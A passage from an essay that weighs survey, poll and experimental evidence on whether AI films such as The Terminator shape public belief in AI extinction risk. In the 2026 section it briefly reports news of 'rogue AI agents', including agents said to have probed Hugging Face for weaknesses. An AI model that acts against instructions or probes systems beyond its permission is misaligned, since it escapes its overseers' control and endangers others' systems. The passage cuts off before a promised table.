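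A warning's resemblance to science fiction can also reasonably affect how much a listener trusts the people who give it, though it isn't evidence against the danger itself. The essay doesn't discuss this effect.

### An expert warning, with invented numbers

Take Ruth, the invented nurse who gives extinction by AI a 5% chance. She hears an expert warn about it. All the numbers here are invented too. Suppose she thinks that experts would give such a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The warning is then four times as likely if the danger is real, and her odds rise from 5:95 to 20:95:

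$$\frac{5}{95}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}=\frac{20}{95}\quad\text{(a probability of about 17\%)}$$

Now suppose Ruth suspects that the expert has seen too many films. She thinks that film-inspired alarm would produce the warning 60% of the time even if there were no danger, and she leaves the 80% as it was:

$$\frac{5}{95}\times\frac{0.8}{0.6}\approx\frac{6.7}{95}\quad\text{(a probability of about 6.6\%)}$$

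The same warning now barely changes her mind. She treats the film as a possible cause of the warning, not as evidence about AI, so she hasn't committed Yudkowsky's fallacy. Her reasoning is valid if the 60% is right, which depends on the expert. Films might explain a vague fear of robots, but they are a poor explanation of a detailed argument about instrumental goals, or of a measurement that other people can repeat.

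A film could make people somewhat more worried about AI and still leave them harder to persuade. If *The Terminator* made Ruth this suspicious, it would also have to raise her starting point from 5% to about 14% for her to end up at the same 17%.

### What the data could show

The mechanisms lead to different expectations about surveys and experiments.

| Where to look | If films mostly build belief | If films mostly lead people to dismiss the danger |
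|---|---|---|
| Open questions about what could end humanity | AI comes to mind easily, so many people name it | People think of films, not of real threats, so few name it |
| Closed questions about AI | People who have seen the films give higher probabilities than similar people who haven't | They give the same or lower probabilities |
| Answers some weeks after a film | The effect lasts, or grows if there is a sleeper effect | Any initial alarm fades once viewers remember that it was only a film |
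| An expert warning that follows a reminder of the films | The warning persuades people at least as well as it would alone | The warning persuades people less |

*The Terminator* and *The Matrix* have been famous for decades, so they can't by themselves explain a sharp change in public opinion within a year or two. News could still have made people take an old idea from the films more seriously. If so, opinion should have changed most among people who had seen the films.

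Films could affect viewers' beliefs even if the average belief doesn't change. If they frighten some viewers and make others scoff, the average could stay the same while the answers spread further apart, so a study of film viewing should report the spread as well as the average.

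## What people name when nobody mentions AI

In December 2022, 38 years after *The Terminator* reached cinemas, only about 7% of a small sample of Americans named AI as a way humanity could end. The share later rose to 34%, with most of the increase coming after April 2024. If films had made AI takeover seem likely, more people should have named it in 2022.

### One question, asked five times

The Existential Risk Observatory recruits respondents on Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. They list the three causes of human extinction they consider most likely, in order of probability. The Observatory counts them as aware if AI or something similar appears anywhere on the list, including "robots" or "computers" but not "technology".

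This rule counts people who write "robots" as a joke. It misses people who write "technology" with AI in mind, and people who write "nuclear war" because they learned from *The Terminator* that a computer might start one.

| Survey | Americans asked | Named AI | Change since the previous survey, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | probably 350 | 7% | |
| April 2023 | 350 | 12% | +5 (margin of error 4) |
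| April 2024 | 300 | 15% | +3 (margin of error 5) |
| December 2025 | 300 | 24% | +9 (margin of error 6) |
| August 2026 | 300 | 34% | +10 (margin of error 7) |

The Observatory's recent posts give a sample size of 300, but the two earliest surveys were larger because they also tested articles and videos. According to Otto Barten's summary, the December 2022 study had 500 American and Dutch participants in ten groups of 50. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports that about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch named AI. If each group came from a single country, only a split of 350 Americans and 150 Dutch people fits both the Dutch figure and the more exact American figure of 6.9%. With so few Dutch participants, the gap between the two countries could easily be chance. The series uses only the American responses.

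The April 2023 survey had seven groups of 50 Americans. The Existential Risk Observatory published the results and described the rise from 6.9% to 12.3% as "a growth of 178 percent". But 12.3 is 178% *of* 6.9, so the growth was 78%.

For a random sample of 300 people of whom 34% name AI, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.34\times 0.66}{300}}\approx 0.054$$

or a little over five points either way. The margin for a change between two surveys is wider, because both results are uncertain. For the change from 24% to 34% it is

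$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.24\times 0.76}{300}+\frac{0.34\times 0.66}{300}}\approx 0.072$$

The ten-point rise is larger than this margin, so it probably isn't due to chance in who answered, though the true rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. Of the four changes, only the one from 12% to 15% is small enough for chance to explain.

These margins assume random samples, but Prolific users are not a random sample of Americans. A commenter on Otto Barten's summary warned that they are quite liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The commenter advised weighting the answers, which means counting some people more than others so that the sample resembles the population. The Observatory's posts don't mention weighting. If every survey drew the same kinds of people, the trend could be about right even if every level is wrong. But people who earn money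 from computer tasks may have noticed AI's progress sooner than most, which would make the trend too steep.

The Existential Risk Observatory says that its method is rough, that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and that the 34% means little on its own. It is more confident that awareness rose during 2026, and tentatively suggests that it rose faster than in the previous two years. The share grew by about half a point a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by one and a quarter points a month after that. The difference between the two rates is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

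The Observatory attributes the early part of the rise to the news coverage that followed the release of ChatGPT, which at least 80% of each group had heard of in April 2023. For 2026, it suggests faster progress in AI and what it calls the "rogue AI summer", which attracted a lot of media attention. Neither explanation involves films, but both rest mainly on timing. The survey didn't ask about films, so it can't show whether the news contributed to the rise partly by reviving an old idea from them.

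### Nearly the same question in Britain

Elsey and Moss's British survey for Rethink Priorities, from the summer of 2024, is a better guide to a whole population. They also used Prolific, but they had a much larger sample and weighted the answers by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote in that year's general election. The language model GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into categories, and people checked the results.

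Climate change came first, with an estimated 58% of British adults naming it. Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction followed with 42%, pandemics with 37%, and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes with 25%. Natural disasters got 10% and AI 9%.

Most dangers were named by a larger share of people in Elsey and Moss's survey, where respondents had to think of their own answers, than in the 2023 YouGov poll, which offered a list. Climate change, for instance, got 58%, compared with 38% in the YouGov poll. Part of the reason is that nearly all of Elsey and Moss's respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two on average. The extra answers should have raised AI's share too, but it was only about half of YouGov's 17%. This suggests that people needed prompting to name AI more than they did for most other dangers, at least in Britain at that time.

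The Observatory got a much higher figure. *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, gives the Observatory's results as 15% for the United States and 19% for the Netherlands and the UK. The American figure matches the survey of April 2024, months before Elsey and Moss found 9%. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The lack of weighting could account for some of it. So could the coding, because the Observatory counts "computers", whereas Elsey and Moss limit their AI category to robots and AI and have a separate one for technology in general. Since two teams asked almost the same question in the same country in the same year and got 15% and 9%, comparisons between their figures are unreliable. In particular, the Observatory's 34% and the British 9% don't show that Americans are four times as aware.

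Few differences between groups of British respondents were clear. Men seemed to name AI a little more often than women, but the data are also consistent with no difference. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name it, which surprised Elsey and Moss because the party's manifesto had not raised the subject. They suggest that Reform voters may have had an answer left for AI because they were much less likely to use one of their three on climate change.

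Comparing the United States, Britain and the Netherlands also shows little about the influence of films, because Hollywood's films are popular in all three. Japan would make a more useful comparison, because its best-known fictional robots include Astro Boy and Doraemon, both friendly to humans. If Japanese respondents named AI as often as Americans who had seen the same news, Hollywood would look less important. Even then, the result would be hard to interpret, because the countries differ in other ways and *The Terminator* is famous in Japan too.

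### What a place in the top three shows

A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* made two objections to its measure, which counts people as aware if they place AI among their top three extinction risks. First, people may know about the danger from AI but think other dangers are more likely. Second, placing AI in the top three can reflect very different beliefs, depending on how likely a person thinks extinction is in general. Ruth counts as unaware because her 5% for AI comes fourth, while someone who gives AI one chance in a thousand counts as aware if they give everything else even less.

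Barten agreed with both points but doubted that they mattered much. He replied that most people see human extinction as extremely unlikely, almost absurd, so very few would have three other serious worries about it.

That may be true of worries, but the question asks for three answers, and about 90% of the British respondents gave three distinct ones. Someone who finds the subject absurd will still write down the dangers that everybody talks about, and AI has to compete with those for a place. The case of the Reform voters suggests how this could work. Because of this competition, AI's share could also rise without anyone changing their mind about AI. The first American survey took place when the COVID-19 pandemic was fresh in people's minds, and if fewer people now write "pandemic", some of the free places will have gone to AI. The Observatory's posts report only the share for AI, so readers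 can't check whether people named other dangers less often.

A low figure for AI doesn't show that people have never heard of AI takeover. Only a quarter of Britons named any cosmic event, though almost everyone has heard, from the story of the dinosaurs if not from *Armageddon*, that an asteroid could wipe us out.

Leaving AI off the list doesn't show that people think the risk negligible. Otto Barten reported that the 500 participants in the December 2022 study, before they had read or watched anything, gave extinction by AI in the next century an average probability of 13.5%. Fewer than 10% of them had named AI. Even if everyone who named it thought extinction by AI certain, they would have contributed less than 10 points to that average, so the rest must have given it almost 4% on average. On the more realistic assumption that those who named AI gave it 50%, the rest gave it over 9%.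 These figures, from Barten's own organisation, fit badly with his earlier conclusion that people who leave AI off their lists think the danger unlikely or far off.

He reasonably replies that percentages are worse evidence than lists. In the later discussion, he wrote that many respondents "just give a number", sometimes a high one, even if they don't see the danger at all. He added that the two measures usually moved in the same direction. A percentage made up on the spot is a poor sign of belief, but that only makes the belief uncertain. It doesn't mean that leaving AI off a list is evidence of disbelief.

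People can also support strong measures without thinking of AI when they hear the word "extinction". According to PauseAI's list, 66% of Americans favoured a government-mandated pause in AI at the time when 15% named AI. If both figures come from the same people, at least half of them wanted a pause but did not name AI.

Another commenter on the December 2025 post thought that with a quarter of the public putting AI in its top three, raising awareness was "just about accomplished". That is probably true if awareness means recognizing the idea when someone mentions it, and it may have been true years earlier. The rise shows that more people now think of AI without being prompted. Somebody explaining AI safety in 2026 is much more likely than in 2022 to meet a listener who already connects AI with extinction, though the figures don't show what that listener imagines or how seriously they take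 it.

### What comes to mind when someone says "AI"

Someone who never thinks of AI when asked about extinction might still think of Skynet when asked about AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. In March 2020, they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about artificial intelligence. Two coders sorted the answers, which could each go into more than one category.

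Nearly half the respondents (48%) said something general about science or technology. Robots were by far the most common answer, given by 554 people, or 29% of the sample. Another 9% gave an example or a use, such as Amazon's Alexa or self-driving cars. Some 13% described AI as a Pandora's box, a technology that gets out of control or does terrible harm, and 9% described it as progress.

Science fiction came up in 11% of the answers. The most common reference was the Terminator or Skynet, which 35 people named, followed by *I, Robot* with 15, the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* with 12 and HAL or *2001* with 10. Five people mentioned *Star Trek*, whose android Data is a friend to the crew. In the category of Pandora's box, 56 people said that AI would take over or end the world. Even if none of these 56 were among the 35 who named the Terminator, fewer than 5% of Americans in 2020 thought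 first of the Terminator or of a takeover.

Science fiction and danger seldom appeared in the same answer. Only about 1% of respondents mentioned both a fictional portrayal and a Pandora's box. People who mentioned only fiction may still have had danger in mind. Many respondents typed just a word or short phrase, and someone who types "Terminator" may feel that the danger goes without saying. Brewer and colleagues point out that people can remember an idea without it being the first thing they think of, so their figures may be too low. The 554 mentions of robots are the biggest uncertainty, since some respondents may have meant the Terminator and others robot vacuum cleaners.

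The public was gloomier about AI than the press. Of the 114 American news stories from March to October 2020 that Brewer and colleagues analysed, 55% presented AI as progress and 33% as a Pandora's box, whereas more of the public described it as a Pandora's box than as progress. The balance of news coverage can't explain all of people's fears, and films are another possible source. Respondents who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention a film, but no more likely than others to describe AI as a Pandora's box. Those who followed technology news were more likely to describe it that way.

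All of this was before most people had used a chatbot. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) collected metaphors for AI from about 1,000 Americans a month between May 2023 and August 2024, also through Prolific. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like ..." and gave a reason. The researchers used software to group about 11,800 usable answers, then merged the groups by hand into 20 kinds of metaphor.

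The most common comparisons were to a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. Robots made up 8%, a category that includes both the Terminator and "a robot that tries to think". No category consists of enemies or conquerors. The closest are a living thing that might grow beyond human control (2%), a god (1%) and a thief who steals people's work and jobs (0.5%). One participant compared AI to a tame wolf, "really cool" but potentially dangerous, which is closer to what AI safety researchers worry about than most films are.

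The absence of enemies may not mean that few people expect an AI takeover. The question was about how AI *works*, and someone who expects AI to destroy humanity could still say that it works like a search engine. About a tenth of the metaphors also fitted none of the 20 categories, and these could include rarer ideas about takeover.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how warm and how competent each metaphor made AI sound, by comparing its wording with lists of words that people associate with those qualities. Every category except the thief was warm on average. The method is clearly wrong about some individual answers, such as "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief", which it rated as warm, but it is likely to do better over thousands of them. Over the period, warmth rose by 41% and the share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34%. Comparisons to friends, teachers, assistants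 and robots became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became less common.

The Observatory's American figure rose from 12% to 15% over roughly the same period, though the rise could be due to chance. People can find AI friendlier even as more of them think it could kill everyone, because they use a friendly assistant today, while extinction is something that might happen within a century. But the friendlier image makes it harder to rely on film robots to explain the danger, because listeners increasingly picture a helpful robot.

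### Takeover in interviews

Interviews can show how people reason in a way that one-word answers can't. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L’Hôte and colleagues, 2021) reports on 25 two-hour interviews with Americans by the FrameWorks Institute, which advises campaigners on how to talk about social problems. The institute was mainly interested in software that makes predictions for the police, child welfare services and hospitals. People did associate AI with "robots taking over", but Alexa and Fitbit exercise trackers came to mind more readily, and some of the gadgets they thought of don't depend on AI at all.

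When takeover did come up, people could reason their way to it. They assumed AI always gets better, so it would replace people in one task after another and eventually surpass them altogether. Conklin and colleagues think the same idea of growing power underlies the science fiction scenarios. It resembles the first step of the two-step argument, superior power, but the second step, different goals, is missing. Interviewees mostly thought of technology as objective and well meant, and blamed any harm on glitches or misuse. On that view, a very powerful AI is dangerous in the wrong hands and otherwise fine. An account of AI takeover in which the designers mean well and the software works as built would be new to them, even if they had seen *I, Robot*.

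In the interviews, even a famous film that matched the subject almost exactly had little influence. In *Minority Report* (2002), the police use psychics to arrest people for murders they haven't yet committed. The interviewers were asking about software that predicts crime, and people did tend to think of it as a kind of fortune teller. Yet to the researchers' surprise, worries about a "Minority Report" society hardly came up, and people mostly liked the idea of catching criminals early.

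Twenty-five interviews can't show how common any of these ideas are, and these took place before ChatGPT was released. The choice of topics also steered people towards policing and healthcare and away from the end of the world. Even so, few interviewees took the warning in *Minority Report* from the film, although its story about predicting crime should have been especially relevant to policing.

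## What people say when a poll names the danger

In the spring of 2015, 44% of Americans said they were worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Seven years later, only about 7% of a small American sample listed AI when asked for likely causes of extinction. The 2015 figure comes from a closed question, and closed questions usually make the public look much more alarmed than open ones do, so the lower figure doesn't mean that worry had collapsed.

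### Before most people had used a chatbot

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, more of what most people knew about AI came from films, so older polls are a good place to look for the influence of films. The Monmouth University Poll telephoned 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, and found 16% very worried and 28% somewhat worried about AI as a threat to the human race. Only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, and 35% had heard nothing. Those who had heard nothing were about as worried (47%) as those who had heard a lot (44%). So news about AI probably wasn't the main source of the worry, and films are an obvious candidate.

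The interviewers may also have influenced the answers. They had described AI as "computers being able to think for themselves". Just before the question about the human race, they asked whether it was a good idea to let such machines make safety decisions at a nuclear power plant, or to use armed drones that decide which buildings to attack. So even people who had never seen *The Terminator* had heard about thinking machines controlling weapons before they answered.

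In April 2019, a poll by Scott Rasmussen found that 57% of 1,004 registered voters considered AI at least somewhat of a threat to the human race. Hot Air's *Poll* (2019) joked that the 57% must include a few people who had never seen the Terminator series, and KREM, a local television station, suggested that AI was especially scary for people who had. Neither gives evidence that the films influenced the answers. The other 43% saw no threat. Since the published figures include no undecided group, some of the 57% may have been unsure.

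The Monmouth University Poll (2023) asked 805 adults the 2015 question again between 26 and 30 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. The share who were worried had risen to 55%, and the share who were very worried had risen from 16% to 25%. Answers about jobs and quality of life had hardly changed, so general pessimism about AI doesn't explain the rise. Nearly three times as many people had heard a lot about AI as in 2015, but as before, they were about as worried as everyone else. If news coverage caused the rise, it must have reached people who didn't think they were following the subject.

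Younger Americans are less likely to have seen the older films, but polls disagree on whether they are less worried. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried, compared with 46% of those under 35. In an online YouGov poll that April, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Comparing age groups therefore doesn't show whether the films influenced people's answers.

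### Lists and percentages in 2023

In some closed questions, people have to choose between dangers. YouGov (2023) has repeatedly asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. "Robots/artificial intelligence" was picked by 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023, when nuclear war was the top choice at 55%. AI was the only item to gain in the 15 months between the 2022 and 2023 polls. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports nearly the same result for the United States, where 16% of 1,128 adult citizens picked AI and 55% picked nuclear war in August 2025.

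The American poll also fits Elsey and Moss's explanation for why Reform UK voters named AI unusually often. Only 12% of Republicans picked climate change as one of their three choices, compared with 56% of Democrats, and slightly more Republicans than Democrats picked AI (18% against 12%).

Other pollsters asked for a probability. On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. Many people gave very low answers, while a minority gave very high ones that pulled up the mean. An estimated 13% of the public would say there was no chance at all. A communicator should therefore expect many listeners to put the risk near zero, even though the average answer was 26%.

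The format of the question matters a great deal too. Rethink Priorities' April survey offered verbal answers, and an estimated 66% of Americans considered extinction by AI "not at all likely". That survey asked about the next 10 and 50 years, so part of the difference is due to the shorter time. But someone who writes 5% might also choose "not at all likely" from a list of phrases. Rethink Priorities itself warns that people who answer in percentages may not fully grasp what their numbers imply.

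### The polls of autumn 2026

By September 2026, AI was a major political subject in the United States, and pollsters asked about it in several national polls within a few weeks. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on a Politico poll by the firm Public First. Kim (2026), writing for a Korean news site, gives the sample and figures for a CNN poll by the firm SSRS, and The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) gives the poll's wording in English. The other two polls in the table are Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

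| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults, online | The risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity | "Almost certain" 17%, "significant" 20%, moderate 26% |
| CNN/SSRS | 16–17 September, 1,206 adults | The possibility that AI could surpass human intelligence | More concerned than excited 88%, more excited 12% |
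| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September, US adults | The possibility that future AI systems could threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October, US adults | How important it is that the government keeps AI under human control | "Extremely" or "very" important, about 80% |

Only the Politico and Quinnipiac questions are about human survival. An AI could surpass human intelligence without harming anyone, and people could dislike that prospect because it threatens their jobs or pride. The AP-NORC question comes close to describing AI takeover, but it is about what the government should do, and few people would call human control unimportant even if they thought AI was perfectly safe.

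The Politico result is the most striking, because 17% is a lot of people to call the destruction of humanity almost certain, but the poll's wording makes it hard to interpret. "Eventually" has no deadline, so someone who expects it in a thousand years could choose the same answer as someone who expects it in ten. And because the poll said "could", a respondent might be almost certain that AI has the power to destroy humanity without expecting it to happen.

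When Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so, which is much closer to AI takeover. A decade earlier, in the February 2016 poll that asked about a robot army, about two-thirds of respondents told CBS News that human intelligence was a greater threat to humanity than artificial intelligence, and 30% said the reverse. The questions differ, but more people seem to have worried about humans than about machines in both years. These results fit poorly with the view that films have taught the public to fear machines with goals of their own.

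Still, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026). That worry could cover anything from one dangerous incident to a takeover.

### Why the same public can look calm or terrified

In British polls, more people express concern about AI when the question mentions it, and many more do when the question is only about AI. Rethink Priorities found that 9% of Britons named AI when they had to think of three dangers themselves. When YouGov gave Britons a list, 17% picked AI. When YouGov asked directly about AI, 75% said they were concerned that it could eventually pose a threat to humanity. That wording covers more than extinction, but the increase from 17% to 75% is still remarkable.

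Prompting explains the first step, but it can't explain much of the second, because both the list and the direct question mention AI. The list limited people to three choices, while people asked about each danger separately can be concerned about all of them. In YouGov's poll of 1,000 American adult citizens from 7 to 11 April 2023, one in ten were concerned about all nine causes of extinction it named. In total, 46% were concerned about AI, which ranked fifth, well behind nuclear weapons and world war at 66% each. The same month, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans for the single most likely cause of extinction, and only 4% chose AI.

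People also tend to go along with whatever an interviewer suggests, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The question "How concerned are you?" makes it easy to say "somewhat" because it implies that worrying is reasonable. In YouGov's poll, 25% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion, one of the nine causes listed, would end the human race. In August 2025, when Americans could pick only three causes, 2% picked aliens. Some of that 25% were probably joking, but others may have felt that it was polite to express a little concern.

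*The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggested that because of the 46% figure, communicators might no longer need to worry as much about sounding like "sci fi". That suggestion calls for caution, because a quarter of the public also expressed concern about aliens, a danger familiar from science fiction. Concern about AI therefore doesn't show that people have stopped thinking of it as science fiction.

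This doesn't explain all the concern, though. An earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, in April 2023, mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction, which critics thought might have pushed people towards concern. In the second poll, YouGov asked first about human extinction in general, then about AI, and mentioned those fears only afterwards. The share concerned about AI stayed at 46%, so Monmouth's talk of drones and nuclear plants may have mattered less than it seems. People also distinguish between dangers. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026, 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race, but at least 37% were very concerned about each of 15 other harms, and 63% about deepfakes. Respondents who merely wanted to be agreeable wouldn't have produced such large differences.

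How concerned people are also doesn't show how likely they think the danger is. Someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction can reasonably be very concerned, given the stakes. In CNN's poll, 87% of respondents were more concerned than excited about the building of data centres, almost the same share as for AI surpassing human intelligence (88%), though hardly anyone expects a data centre by itself to wipe out humanity.

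Answers about concern can even be inconsistent. In its second 2023 poll, before naming any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race ought to be concerned about its end, so the share concerned about nuclear weapons should have been no higher than 43%, but it was 66%. YouGov compares this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. A specific danger is easier to picture, and as in Carroll's experiment with the 1976 election, picturing something can make it seem more likely.

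The films might raise the figures in closed polls because the word "AI" reminds people of Skynet, which makes extinction easier to imagine. If so, naming AI should produce much more concern than leaving the cause vague. Early in 2026, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% of Americans were concerned. In the survey that spring, 45% were concerned when the question named AI. The four-point gap is small and could be chance. But "a technology" also brings nuclear weapons to mind, which could hide a larger effect of naming AI.

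Even people who think extinction is likely may not treat it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. One voter in four thought extinction likely but didn't choose AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. "Don't care" is a little harsh, because voters have to think about prices and healthcare now and could choose only two issues. Still, a voter who sincerely expected to die in an AI takeover within a few years would surely have chosen AI as one of them.

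### What happened in 2026

The best evidence that opinion changed during 2026 comes from the Existential Risk Observatory's open question, on which the share of Americans naming AI rose from 24% in December 2025 to 34% in August 2026. Closed polls are harder to compare because their wording keeps changing. When YouGov asked about AI ending the human race in April 2023, 46% were concerned. A late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, used very similar wording and found only 36% concerned. YouGov's figure was 45% in spring 2026, so concern had only returned to its earlier level.

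Quinnipiac's 73% in September is much higher than YouGov's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable. Quinnipiac's wording, that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, is easier to agree with than YouGov's, that it "will cause the end of the human race". YouGov also let people answer "not sure", which 18% chose, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, about 55% were concerned in YouGov's survey and 74% in Quinnipiac's. Some of the remaining gap is probably a real change, but we can't tell how much from these two polls.

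The events of that summer and September could plausibly explain such a change. Quinnipiac introduced its results by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which are AI systems that act without or against human instructions. The Express Tribune reported that Elon Musk had called for slower development of advanced AI, as had Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. It also reported on 16 September that rogue agents from OpenAI had looked for weaknesses in Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, two months before a major hack. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

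The films were as famous in December 2025 as in August 2026, so they can't have caused the rise alone. They can't explain the 2024 dip alone either, since people hadn't forgotten them that year. Any of the company leaders' warnings that came in September were too late to affect the Observatory's August survey.

Politics seems to have mattered too. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. President Trump had dismissed warnings about extinction, and his supporters may have followed his lead. Both groups have had the same films for decades, so the films can't explain why their views diverged.

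The films could still have made people more ready to fear AI. Nuclear war is a useful comparison. In January 2022, 43% of Britons picked it as a likely cause of human extinction, and after Russia invaded Ukraine the share jumped to 61%, according to YouGov. The invasion clearly caused the jump, but only because people already knew, after more than 75 years, what nuclear weapons were and what they could do. In the same way, a report of a rogue AI agent might frighten someone more if they have already seen a computer turn against its operators in a film.

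The comparison somewhat overstates the films' influence, since people also know about nuclear weapons from Hiroshima and the Cold War. An alarming event also doesn't always move a familiar danger up the list. In January 2022, after nearly two years of Covid, only 30% of Britons picked a pandemic, fewer than picked nuclear war or climate change. To find out whether the films made people readier to see AI as a danger, a pollster would have to ask the same people which films they had seen and what they thought of AI, both before and after a summer like that of 2026.

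Other explanations involve neither films nor rogue agents. Some of the concern is older than both the summer and ChatGPT. In Britain, the share of people who wanted the government to plan for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in early 2022, which YouGov called the biggest single change in its survey. In the United States, AI made the top ten in Chapman University's yearly survey of fears for the first time in 2026, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Harm to politics came third and harm to the economy seventh, and Chapman had collected the answers in the spring. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also report growing concern, including about jobs. People who worry about their jobs might give a gloomier answer to any question about AI, including one about extinction. Quinnipiac's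 polls are evidence against this, because the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and September.

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, was quoted in coverage of the AP-NORC poll. He worried most about losing his job, and imagined self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. But he also brought up "a movie called 'Terminator,' where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to it. The film may have made the news more believable to him, or just given him an easy way to describe a fear he had for other reasons.

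## Does watching AI films change what people think of AI?

Ron Theusch's remark can't show that *The Terminator* made him afraid of AI, because nobody knows what he would think if he had never seen it. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by comparing frequent and infrequent viewers of science fiction, and by showing film images or whole films to randomly chosen people. On average, frequent viewers like AI about as much as everyone else, and a picture of the Terminator has little effect by itself. One experiment suggests that the picture can strengthen a written warning, which should surprise communicators who worry about comparisons to the film.

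Almost all of these studies measured support for AI or for some use of it. Only one included a question about whether AI could take over the world, and none included a question about how likely that was. The studies are therefore better evidence on whether films make people like or dislike AI than on whether films change how likely people think an AI takeover is.

### People who watch a lot of science fiction

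In the spring of 2020, Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 US residents for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). On a list of things AI can do, 19% ticked "take over the world" and 51% ticked "replace human jobs". People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were about as likely as the rest to tick "take over the world". But people may be poor judges of where their ideas come from, and someone who picked up this one from *The Matrix* 20 years ago might now name only the news.

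Nader and colleagues found a link that looks stronger when they asked whether entertainment portrays AI realistically. They report that people who thought it did were 1.3 times more likely to believe that AI could take over the world. That figure is an odds ratio, and the percentages behind it are less impressive. Of the 455 people who found AI in entertainment realistic, 24% ticked the takeover option, compared with 19% of the 175 who found it unrealistic. With groups this small, that gap could easily be due to chance. They do report a statistically significant link, but their test seems to have included the many people with no opinion about realism, of whom only about 15% ticked the takeover option. The clearest difference may therefore be between people who have opinions about AI and people who don't.

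Even if a link were well established, the belief could come first, since someone who already believes that AI could take over will find films about it more realistic. Excluding people who were neither optimistic nor pessimistic about the future of AI, 83% of those who found AI in entertainment realistic were optimistic, compared with 64% of those who found it unrealistic. Perhaps they were thinking of friendlier AI characters. Even for the Terminator films, only 35% of respondents called the portrayal of AI negative, while 40% called it mixed and 16% positive.

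Before the survey, Nader and colleagues showed clips from *Terminator 2* to focus groups at the University of Texas at Austin and asked whether an AI apocalypse was a justified worry. Only one participant called a doomsday scenario realistic, and that person expected it to look nothing like the film. They described an AI that is "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" and destroys everyone by accident while trying to optimise some product. This is much closer than Skynet to what AI safety researchers worry about. But the groups included computer science students, so the participant may well have heard the argument before.

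The best survey evidence comes from Brewer and colleagues, because they questioned the same people twice. In March 2020, they asked 1,936 American adults what first came to mind about AI and how often they watched science fiction. They also asked whether people supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI altogether. They combined the last three answers into a score from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly in favour). About six months later, they asked 1,205 of the same people those three questions again.

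Science fiction viewing was not significantly related to support for AI in March, and it didn't predict how people's support changed by the autumn. Each step up the viewing scale, which ran from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, went with a change of 0.02 points in support (standard error 0.03). Over the whole scale, this is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.1 points to a rise of about 0.2. Brewer and colleagues controlled for sex, age, education, income, race, politics, religious attendance, total television viewing, reliance on technology and deference to scientists.

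Viewing did seem to matter in combination with other habits. The table shows the support for AI that the study's statistical model predicts for the autumn.

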